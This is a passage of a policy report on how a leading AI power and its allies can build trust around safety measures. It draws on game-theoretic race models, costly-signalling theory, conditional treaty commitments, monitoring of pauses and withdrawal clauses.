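The White House Accord would not slow this race, according to Gan, because it calls for safety controls and audits but leaves each lab to choose its own speed. Audits might still make the labs do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also kept to a common pace, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

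Part of the benefit disappears because the labs respond to better safety by racing harder. They raise their research share to 75% and leave nothing for their customers. The model probably exaggerates this response, since its labs earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff period. Real companies would lose a great deal of revenue by doing this.

Gan finds that the labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability research immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would affect the hazard from one shared frontier. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private. Foreign competitors could also use the published research. The model leaves out deliberate misuse, which publication might make easier.

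### A scenario, not an estimate

Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the risk from any company. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The model therefore can't be used to predict how fast real labs will race, only to indicate how much difference a common rule or one lab's restraint would make if the assumptions were right.

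A common rule keeps its advantage even if the estimated danger is much lower. If racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. Other assumptions matter more. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, the labs would not choose a 50% share, however weak or strong the contest between them. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

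For the question of trust, the most important limitation is that each lab chooses one research share for the whole period. It cannot slow down for three months to see whether the others follow, or speed up again when they don't. Real companies can do both, so one lab's restraint might achieve more than the 57% suggests. (Gan studies the detection of cheating in a separate paper on agreements between countries.)

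### If labs can watch each other

The companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do respond to each other. The leader's restraint can achieve much more there than in Gan's model if the rival also slows down once it has caught up, but achieves nothing lasting if the rival keeps racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when companies can hide their progress until deployment, a secret lead is also permanent, because the other company can race once it finds out but never makes up the lost ground. Pacing fails if the danger is low enough, no matter how short the delay before deployment, but it can survive any delay if the danger is so high that even a large lead isn't worth the extra risk.

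Between these extremes, pacing can last only if the delay stays within some maximum. With the profit figures used earlier and safety knowledge advancing at half the companies' top speed, that maximum roughly triples when the risk rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting a company's internal progress before it deploys anything. METR might do this through its access to Anthropic, if it can tell Anthropic's rivals what it finds about the company's speed.

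In that model, each company knows what kind of rival it faces, even when it cannot see what the rival is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds doubt about whether the rival is rational or a type that never stops. A company can stop permanently at any time, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay.

If each company thinks the other is very unlikely to be rational, both race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may either both stop immediately or race forever. With high trust, a company is willing to stop first, and two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

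The companies can need little trust in each other to stop racing. With one set of the paper's illustrative figures and an average delay of two time units, racing is inevitable only if each company puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. If a company puts that chance above about 17%, stopping first is worthwhile. The thresholds are low because the companies would gain more than eight times as much by stopping together as by racing forever. If the risk of disaster is 40% lower, a company must be about 38% confident that the other is rational before it will stop first.

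Faster news about a rival can make cooperation harder as well as easier. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational. With the same figures, they can agree to stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6. An evaluator that shortens the delay to somewhere between these two values could therefore encourage each company to wait for the other.

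### Would states do better?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each decides whether to develop AI at a normal speed or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. They choose at the same time, with the same information, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

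When being first is worth more than the perceived risks of acceleration, both countries will probably accelerate. When the risks seem greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The two can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate that are based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

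Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they argue that a country afraid enough of losing control of superintelligence would accept a moratorium out of self-interest. In their model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

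In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that trust makes a difference only when a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Below that range, each country races even if it knows the other will pause, and above it, each pauses even if it knows the other will race.

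They face a trust dilemma, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust", only between those values. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, a country will pause when it is at least 48% confident that the other will too. If it is five times as bad, 20% confidence is enough. As in the earlier example of guarding weights, a country that fears catastrophe more can pause with less trust in the other.

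Trust in the leader does not help in the situation called "Subversion". Suppose the leading country would have a 90% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. But the rival can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses, so it races even though it knows the leader has kept its word.

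Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, which would make a moratorium more likely. But the government actions they cite date mostly from 2023 and 2024, before governments became less enthusiastic about AI safety in 2025. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, a country that pauses can still win the race, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a lasting ban.

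### Is there a promise to doubt?

None of these models includes a promise that a company or country might break. They include other kinds of uncertainty, which are easy to mistake for doubt about commitment.

| Model | What the parties may not know |
|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | How capable their rivals are |
| Gan | Nothing about the restrained lab, whose pace is certain |
| Fudenberg and Koh, hidden progress | What the rival has developed but not yet deployed |
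| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival is a type that would ever stop, and for a while whether it has stopped |
| Abraham and colleagues, basic game | What the rival is choosing at the same moment |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether anyone can build superintelligence, and who would win |

*Racing to Ruin* comes closest to modelling doubt about the leader's commitment. The doubt in its model is similar to an ally's, who may wonder whether the leader is the kind of government or company that will ever give something up for safety. But a leader that sincerely means to slow down may still break its promise after an election or under pressure from investors. The model rules out this problem by assuming that a company that stops can never start again.

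If the real race resembles Gan's, doubt about the leader explains little of the risk, because the other labs would respond weakly even if they were sure of its restraint. If it is closer to the "Trust" situation, doubt could make the difference between a pause and a race. Even then, the leader will pause only if it is confident enough that the follower will too. With three or more developers, the leader's rivals must also trust one another, so even a leader with a perfect record could fail to bring about a common pace.

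## What signals do leaders and allies send, and which can be believed?

An ally can't see whether the leader means to keep a promise, so it has to judge from what the leader says and does. It learns little from a promise that the leader loses nothing by making, because a leader that intended to break its word would make the same promise. For example, a president who means to act on the results of British safety tests will say so, but so will one who only wants Britain to keep paying for the tests.

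A signal is stronger evidence of a leader's sincerity the more likely a sincere leader is to send it compared with an insincere one. Suppose an ally thinks the leader is equally likely to be either, and that a sincere leader would send a certain signal 90% of the time and an insincere one 30%. Of 100 leaders, half of them sincere, 45 sincere and 15 insincere ones would send it, so seeing the signal raises the ally's trust from 50% to 75%. Only 5 of the 40 who stay silent are sincere, so silence lowers the ally's trust to 12.5%. If both kinds of leader sent the signal 90% of the time, as they might with a promise that requires no sacrifice, the ally's trust would stay at 50%.

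In the earlier example, an ally guarded its model weights if it thought the leader was more than 40% likely to do its part, and also delayed a release if it thought this was more than 60% likely. If sincere leaders always do their part and insincere ones never do, an ally that thinks the leader is 50% likely to be sincere will guard its weights but not delay a release. It will do both if the leader sends the signal, and neither if the leader stays silent.

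When allies expect reassurance, leaving it out does more harm than giving it does good. In May 2017, President Trump omitted a passage supporting Article 5, the members' promise to defend each other, from his speech at NATO's headquarters. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, describes the allies' surprise and quotes Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor, saying that Europeans should "really take our fate into our own hands". Including the passage would probably have changed few minds, because American reassurance was so common.

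A signal that persuades a fairly trusting ally may not persuade a suspicious one. If an ally's trust starts at 10%, the same signal raises it only to 25%, which is too low to justify even guarding model weights.

Leaders' statements can be informative even when lying carries no direct penalty. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites a result by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that parties can communicate more precisely when their interests are closer. The United States and Britain both want hospitals to repair a flaw that an AI model could exploit, so Britain can generally believe an American warning about it. Their interests differ more when an American company would lose customers by delaying a model. Bad news is also easier to believe, since an insincere leader that wanted its allies' help would be unlikely to tell them it planned to ignore their findings.

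### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to make a signal costly. The leader can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if it breaks its word, for instance by promising something in public so that voters will punish it for backing down. Or it can sink costs by taking a loss now, regardless of what it does later. The usual example is mobilising troops.

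A sincere leader wants its allies' help with a joint effort, while an insincere one will take what they give and then break its promise. If being believed is worth 10 to the sincere leader and 6 to the insincere one, a signal with a sunk cost of 8 separates them, because only the sincere leader gains by sending it.

But an insincere leader may gain more from being believed. If the allies delay their models while the leader's own companies take their customers, the allies' trust might be worth 12 to the leader. It would then pay the 8 even more willingly than a sincere leader. Tying hands still works. If breaking the promise brings a penalty of 13, an insincere leader would lose 1 by making and breaking the promise, while a sincere leader expects never to face the penalty.

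America's adversaries may fear that the United States would use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that an aggressive US government would have the most to gain from calming them, so it would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful one would. The signals an ally should trust depend on the safety measure. A leader gains little by cheating on shared testing, so a large testing budget may be good evidence of sincerity. But it can gain a lot by cheating on a joint delay, so an ally should want a penalty for breaking that promise.

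In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Tying hands was already a familiar idea in American strategy. After 1945 the United States had to convince others that it would go to war for distant interests. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with working out in the 1950s why a state might limit its own choices to convince others.

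However, somebody has to impose the penalty for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters might care more about a promise to an ally, but few will have heard of an agreement about testing AI models. Other governments can punish the leading country only while it needs something from them, and powerful AI might make it need them less.

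Elections create a further difficulty, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift problem". A signal may show what the present government wants but give little evidence of what the next one will want. For example, an ally might have 75% trust in the present government but only 25% in its possible successor, and see a 40% chance that the successor will be in office when the promise falls due. The ally's overall trust is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, which is too low for a delayed release.

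### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It used four kinds of signal instead of Fearon's two. The political scientist Kai Quek identified the other two by noticing that Fearon's pair differ both in whether the cost falls now or later and in whether it depends on what the sender does afterwards. An instalment cost falls later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. A reducible cost falls now, but the sender recovers some of it by doing what it said it would. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters will suffer less if it carries out a threat of war.

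In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that a country had threatened war over some territory and had sent a signal whose cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 10. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

| Signal | An AI example from CSET | Average rating at costs of 0, 2 and 10 |
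|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Building facilities to test AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Promising in public to test models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | Investing in models that people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Small costs made no significant difference except when the sender could recover them. Quek thinks a weak signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a strong one. Even high instalment costs were not significantly more convincing than a free threat, perhaps because people discounted a payment that would come later or might never be made.

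The wording of the signals must also have affected the ratings a good deal. At a cost of 0, all four signals were the same costless threat, but their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a larger difference than the effect of a high sunk cost. The participants were also judging threats between two unnamed countries, while an official who has dealt with Washington for years would have much more evidence than a sentence about costs.

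Some of CSET's examples fit their category only under certain conditions. A public promise to test models ties a government's hands only if somebody will notice and object if the tests stop. Building a test facility is a sunk cost, but staff salaries are instalments, which a later government can stop paying.

### A small first step

In Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, each side is unsure whether the other is trustworthy. A trustworthy side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd finds that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if trustworthy sides will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

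The earlier numbers show how a limited first step might do this. A sincere leader gains 10 if its ally ends up cooperating fully, while an insincere one gains 6 by exploiting the ally. The leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the ally will respond, so a sincere leader will give up as much as 5 to take a first step that would win the ally's trust, and an insincere one as much as 3. If the step requires giving up 4, only a sincere leader will take it, so the ally can infer that a leader who does is sincere. If it requires giving up only 1, either kind will take it and the ally learns nothing about which kind it faces. Neither kind will take a step that requires giving up 7.

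The first step might be letting foreign testers examine one unreleased model, long before anyone discusses delaying a whole generation of them. That step can't be too small, though. The range of useful steps also depends on how much the leader trusts the ally. A sincere leader who puts the chance of a response at 30% instead of 50% will give up no more than 3, and the useful range shrinks to between 1.8 and 3. If an insincere leader stands to gain 12, no first step of this kind will distinguish it from a sincere one.

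Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Quek's results are less encouraging about small steps, but they suggest letting the leader recover the cost by keeping its promise. Patell and Guest discuss a version of this in which the United States would place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. They admit that governments have hardly any experience with such arrangements.

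### How believable are real signals?

An American administration could try to reassure its allies in at least six ways, which differ in cost, visibility and how easily it or its successor could reverse them.

| Signal | Cost to the leader | Visibility | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost none | High | Very easy, in the next speech |
| Executive order | Some conflict with industry | High | Easy, since any president can revoke it |
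| Statute | A long fight in Congress | High | Hard, though officials may enforce it weakly |
| Multi-year funding | Large, but mostly in later years | High for the total, low for what it buys | Fairly easy, by cutting later years |
| Foreign evaluators' access | Some secrecy, and perhaps a later release | High for the evaluators, low for the public | Very easy, within days |
| Published audits | Embarrassment, and possibly help to attackers | High | Impossible for past reports, easy for future ones |

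A statute is in principle the strongest of these signals because it binds later governments as well as the present one, which no speech or order can do. But legislators can still change or delay it, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect.

The executive order of June 2026, which asked developers to submit models for testing, was a weaker signal. Lobbying reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An ally might conclude that the administration would accept only a little opposition from industry. Quek's participants found half-hearted signals like this no more convincing than ones that required no sacrifice.

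Access for foreign evaluators looks poor in the last column. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later because of the American export order. Still, evaluators notice at once when a government withdraws their access, while they may not learn for years that officials have stopped enforcing a law. Access is therefore more useful for checking the leader's present conduct than for predicting what it will do in two years.

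The EU also received opposite signals from Anthropic, which wanted to share its model, and the US government, which did not. CSET notes that matching messages from governments and companies can make a commitment more believable. When the messages conflict, an ally has to work out which party will decide, as the government did in June.

Published audits are harder to fake than most signals, provided that the auditor is independent. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper about how AI companies show good intentions, gives three tests for a signal: how hard it is to fake, whether its meaning varies by context, and whether its meaning changes over time. An audit could fail the last test if companies learned to write long reports that reveal little. CSET adds that transparency can conflict with security, since a report on a model's weaknesses may help someone exploit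 them.

A company's costly act can also be ambiguous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had decided not to release to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the decision as unusual and says Anthropic made it because the model was too good at cyberattacks. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems first. It seemed to be giving up revenue for the sake of safety, but TPI Media Group reported scepticism as well as alarm, and pointed out that awe of its technology helps Anthropic's business and would make its shares more attractive if it were listed. Outsiders do not know the value of the publicity or of the lost sales, and if the publicity was worth more, an insincere company would have done the same thing.

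### Signals with more than one audience

A public signal to allies also reaches rivals and voters. A leader that delays a model to reassure its allies may convince a rival that now is the time to catch up, and its own voters that it is giving away an advantage. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, describes a similar problem over Taiwan, where officials are very sensitive to the level of American commitment. American officials usually affirm some commitment to defend the island while supporting the "one China" policy. Taiwan gets less reassurance than it would like because a stronger statement might provoke China or encourage Taiwan to take risks.

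Allies may interpret the same act differently. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) warns that restraint in a crisis, such as a decision not to deploy mobile weapons, could look like abandonment. A government that mainly fears accidents with American models would welcome an American pause. One that relies on American technology to stay ahead of China might see the pause as a sign that its protector was weakening, and both might be right about their own interests.

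The leader could reassure its allies in private, but Patell and Guest regard this as a standard case of cheap talk. Nobody else hears the promise, so only the ally will complain if the leader breaks it. Access for foreign evaluators partly avoids this dilemma, because the ally sees exactly what it gets and voters hardly notice. Patell and Guest think regular meetings also help a little, since repeated assurances give some evidence that the leader's aims have not changed.

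An ally should also allow for the politics that keep a sincere leader quiet. If sincere leaders would send a public signal only 40% of the time, because they fear voters or rivals, and insincere leaders would do so 10% of the time, silence should lower the ally's trust that the leader is sincere from 50% to 40%. An ally that ignored those fears would read too much into the silence and lower its trust to 12.5%.

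### When allies exaggerate their doubts

Allies also send signals about themselves, and the most convincing ones also require a sacrifice. In 1950, Australia still saw Japan as its main threat and opposed its recovery. In 1951, it accepted a generous peace treaty with Japan. At the time, Australia wanted an alliance with the United States, which wanted Japan to be strong.

An ally sacrifices much less when it complains about the leader's reliability, and it can profit from complaining. Blankenship argues that a protector gives up bargaining power whenever it reassures an ally, because the ally stops worrying about abandonment, but that the United States did so anyway when an ally could credibly seek security by other means. His studies of West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s show American officials using reassurance to discourage allies from acquiring nuclear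 weapons or improving relations with the Soviet Union. East Germany similarly got a reluctant Soviet Union to agree to the Berlin Wall by threatening to move closer to China.

An ally that wants early access to American models has a reason to sound more doubtful than it is, particularly if it can point to Chinese models as an alternative. Chatham House expected allies to compete for access after the June episode, and the G7 had already discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". Doubt also gives a finance minister who already wants to cut the testing budget a respectable excuse, which is that there is no point in paying for tests the Americans will ignore.

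The leader, in turn, has to judge whether an ally that complains honestly doubts its commitment or is free-riding. Suppose Washington thinks the two are equally likely. If 90% of honest doubters complain and 80% of free-riders do, a complaint raises the chance of honest doubt from 50% to only 53%. Paying for a replacement would be stronger evidence. If 60% of honest doubters do this and 10% of free-riders do, it raises the chance to 86%. In practice the evidence is weaker, because governments also build computing centres for economic growth.

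Complaining carries some risk, which makes it slightly more believable. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) argues that a message can be informative even when sending it requires no sacrifice, because the sender knows that changing another state's view of its intentions is dangerous. An ally that complains too convincingly may persuade Washington that it is about to leave, and then be left out of the next round of tests.

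### How one ally's cut spreads

Allies also watch one another's contributions. If Britain, which knows American developers well, cut its testing budget, France might suspect that Britain had learned something bad about Washington, even if the real reason was a budget deficit.

In a hypothetical case, France and Japan each see a 65% chance that the leader is reliable, which is enough for them to join a joint delay. They think an ally like Britain cuts its effort 40% of the time when the leader is reliable and 60% when it is not. Seeing Britain's cut lowers France's trust to about 55%, so France drops out as well. Japan then sees two cuts. If it treats them as separate evidence, its trust falls to about 45%. But France was only reacting to Britain, so its cut adds no new information, and Japan's trust should have fallen only to 55%. A fourth ally that started at 65% and counted three separate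 cuts would fall to about 35%, low enough that it would also stop guarding its model weights.

The leader has done nothing during this sequence. An ally could prevent some of the damage by explaining why it is cutting its contribution. But an explanation is easy to give, and a government that had lost confidence in the leader might also blame its budget deficit to avoid offending Washington.

### When the leader takes doubt for free-riding

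Whether a leader should press or reassure allies that are doing less depends on why they are holding back. For example, an ally might be 55% confident in the leader's commitment, which is enough for it to guard its model weights but not to join a delay. If the leader assumes the ally is free-riding and threatens to end its access to models, that confidence might fall to 35%, and the ally would stop guarding its weights. The leader would then take this as proof of free-riding, and making another threat would worsen the problem.

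The opposite mistake is to reassure a free-rider, which may then do even less. Military history partly supports both fears. American threats got West Germany and South Korea to do more, but Blankenship also concludes that allies look for alternatives when their protector deliberately casts doubt on its promises. He suggests combining threats with assurances. That would be harder in AI because Washington has interrupted access suddenly and for its own reasons, so an ally may not believe that good behaviour will protect it.

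An ally's choice of which work to cut could give the leader some idea of its motives. A free-rider would drop tests that the Americans already do well, while an ally that doubts American commitment would drop work that depends on the Americans. But governments rarely publish their AI budgets in enough detail to show the difference, and ministries in the same government may be cutting for different reasons.

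## Which arrangements keep allies contributing when the leader is doubted?

A believable signal makes an ally trust the leader more. The leader and the ally can also agree on terms that let the ally contribute without much trust, usually by reducing what the ally loses if the leader breaks its word. Governments have tried several such terms in arms control and climate policy but hardly any in AI, so most of the evidence comes from models, experiments and old treaties.

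### Acting only once the leader has acted

In the earlier example of a joint delay, an ally that acted first could expect 15*p* − 9, where *p* is the probability that the leader does its part, so it had to be more than 60% confident that the leader would. Suppose instead that the ally's duty starts only once the leader has acted. The ally then gains 10 and gives up 4 if the leader acts, and loses nothing if it doesn't. It can expect 6*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is above zero. At even odds, the ally can expect to gain 3 under this arrangement, compared with a loss of 1.5 if it acts first.

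A minimum-participation clause protects a group of states in a similar way, because the treaty binds none of them until enough have ratified it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty to limit the computing power behind advanced AI, would need only two ratifications, so any two countries could bring it into force and restrain themselves while the United States and China carried on. Requiring American ratification would protect allies much better, but it would also let a single president keep the treaty from taking effect.

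The clause's effect depends on what triggers the ally's duty. If the duty starts when the leader signs, the ally no longer has to guess whether the leader will join, but it must still guess whether the leader will keep its word. If the duty starts only when the leader acts, the leader has to hold back alone for a while, and it may doubt that the ally will follow. If each insists that the other act first, neither will act.

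Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose that countries bind themselves on condition that others do the same. They link free-riding under the Paris Agreement to most national targets being unconditional. If three countries each promised to protect their AI models provided the other two did, all three obligations would take effect together, though someone would still have to enforce them.

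The parties can also divide the measure into steps. Suppose they split a ten-month delay into monthly steps, each with a tenth of the gains and losses, and the ally continues only while the leader does. If the leader never meant to hold back, the ally loses 0.9 in the first month instead of 9 over the whole delay. If a reliable leader holds back for all ten months, the ally's expected payoff is 6*p* − 0.9(1 − *p*), so it will take part when *p* is above about 13%. However, a leader that plans to cheat might hold back for nine months and release its model in the tenth.

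Waiting to see what the leader does also reduces the ally's benefit. If it halves the benefit, the clause is worth only *p* × (5 − 4), or *p*, and an ally that is more than about 64% confident would do better to act first.

Experimental support for conditional promises is mixed. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, had one leader and three followers contribute to a public good. They found that a leader's conditional promise may raise contributions if it is credible and keeping it affects how well the followers do. In another experiment, inspired by the Paris Agreement, pledges took effect only if the whole group approved them. The researchers suggested that this let people learn how cooperative their partners were without taking a risk.

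Voters may be harder to persuade with conditional pledges. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten countries with large carbon emissions. Only unconditional pledges increased public support for ambitious policy in other countries, perhaps because people take a condition as a sign of reluctance. A conditional promise may therefore protect the government that makes it without persuading anyone abroad to do more.

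### Monitoring and penalties

An ally that has started contributing needs a way to tell if the leader quietly stops. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled pairs of teams racing to build an AI system. In their main example, a careless team moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, but may suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. Before the race, each team can pledge to be careful, and the pledge counts only if the other team makes it too. If one team breaks the pledge, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down. Teams that refuse to pledge face no penalty. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most.

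When the chance of disaster is between a third and about 78%, both teams would do better by being careful, but without pledges or penalties they tend to become careless. In the lower part of that range, the most successful teams pledged, kept their word to partners who had also pledged, and punished cheats. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams pledged and then broke their word.

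Han and colleagues prefer voluntary pledges to a penalty on all careless teams, because such a penalty also discourages fast development where the risk is low. But in their model, "low" means any chance of disaster up to one in three, because the model includes only the racing teams' own losses. A government that also counted harm to everyone else would set the limit far lower.

The finding about punishment that also hurts the punisher is bad news for America's allies. They can slow American developers down. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. ASML is Dutch, and two of the three memory makers are South Korean. But if the Netherlands or South Korea withheld these products over a broken promise on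 AI safety, it would lose a great deal of trade and might put its American military protection at risk.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring two rival countries would need to keep a pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Both stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capabilities work, and if the other finds out in time, it resumes too and they are back in a race.

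Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 1 from a race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer. If cheating has a 32% chance of being discovered in time, a country that cheats can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, no more than it gets by keeping the agreement. So inspectors can deter cheating without being very likely to catch it. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would succeed about two times in three.

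Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. Under Gan's condition, an agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays within that limit. At the start of the pause, this monitoring costs each country about 0.86. A secret programme would then need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years it would need less than 6, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. Inspectors would have less time to find it and would have to look harder, raising the cost to 1.8 for each country. That is more than either gains by pausing, so both would rather race.

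| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to respond after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
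| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable relative to cheating. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until so late in the 36-month pause that a cheat could no longer catch up before its planned end.

The payoffs and monitoring costs are invented, so the dates are mainly useful for comparing the assumptions. The dates are also sensitive to the assumed risks of a race. When Gan uses the much higher risks from a simulated race, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than resume racing, so its threat to respond isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, but by about month 10 the monitoring is too expensive.

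An ally such as Britain is in a weaker position than the follower in this model. If the follower catches the leader cheating, it can restart its own programme, but Britain has no comparable programme. Britain might learn from inspectors that the United States had broken its word and still have no way to respond. But allies already share intelligence and trade with each other, so they may need less monitoring than rivals.

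Inspectors would also miss some things. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Research is even harder to monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop.

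Scher lists 28 checks, including stationing auditors permanently inside AI developers. The US nuclear regulator has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are a step in this direction, but the companies chose them and agreed the terms. An ally that doubted Washington would have more reason to believe reports from its own staff.

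### Leaving with notice

An ally may trust the current American government but fear the next one. An exit rule can require a new president to give warning before leaving an agreement, though it can't force them to stay. If the warning gives the ally's companies time to prepare their own releases, they might lose customers worth 1 instead of 5 when the leader leaves. The ally would then join the delay at about 45% confidence in the leader's commitment instead of 60%.

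Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment can end. Most of the arms treaties allow a state to leave after "extraordinary events", usually with three to twelve months' notice. For a limit on the computing power used to train AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out when it was safe to relax the limit. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the term by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

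The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If an outsider started building one, the members could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. This suits a leader that worries about outsiders, but four months is short notice for an ally that worries about the leader. The quickest plan for building a gigawatt data centre, the largest kind, takes 12 months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft treaty, requires 12 months' notice and places duties on the state that leaves.

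If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. International law generally doesn't let a state leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the other parties consent or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. Omitting the clause would therefore reassure allies once the leader had signed. But a great power is less likely to sign a treaty it can't leave, so a strict exit rule may keep out the state whose promise the allies want.

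A leader can also ignore an agreement without leaving it, and an exit rule gives allies no warning of that. Russia, for example, suspended its part in New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, alleging that the United States wasn't complying.

A promise to give allies notice before cutting off their access to models would be a much smaller commitment than a treaty, but it could still be useful. When Washington interrupted foreign access to American models in June and September 2026, no agreement obliged it to warn its allies first. Sixty days' notice, for example, would let British testers finish the work they had started. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and would then decide for itself what counted as one.

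### Payment in kind

Leaders can also offer technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, describes a technology race in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of dangerous work in return. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though American protection of allies also helps explain this.

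Money works less well than shared knowledge in the model. Once the leader is so far ahead that the follower can no longer race, the leader has no reason to keep paying, and a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain sometimes works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

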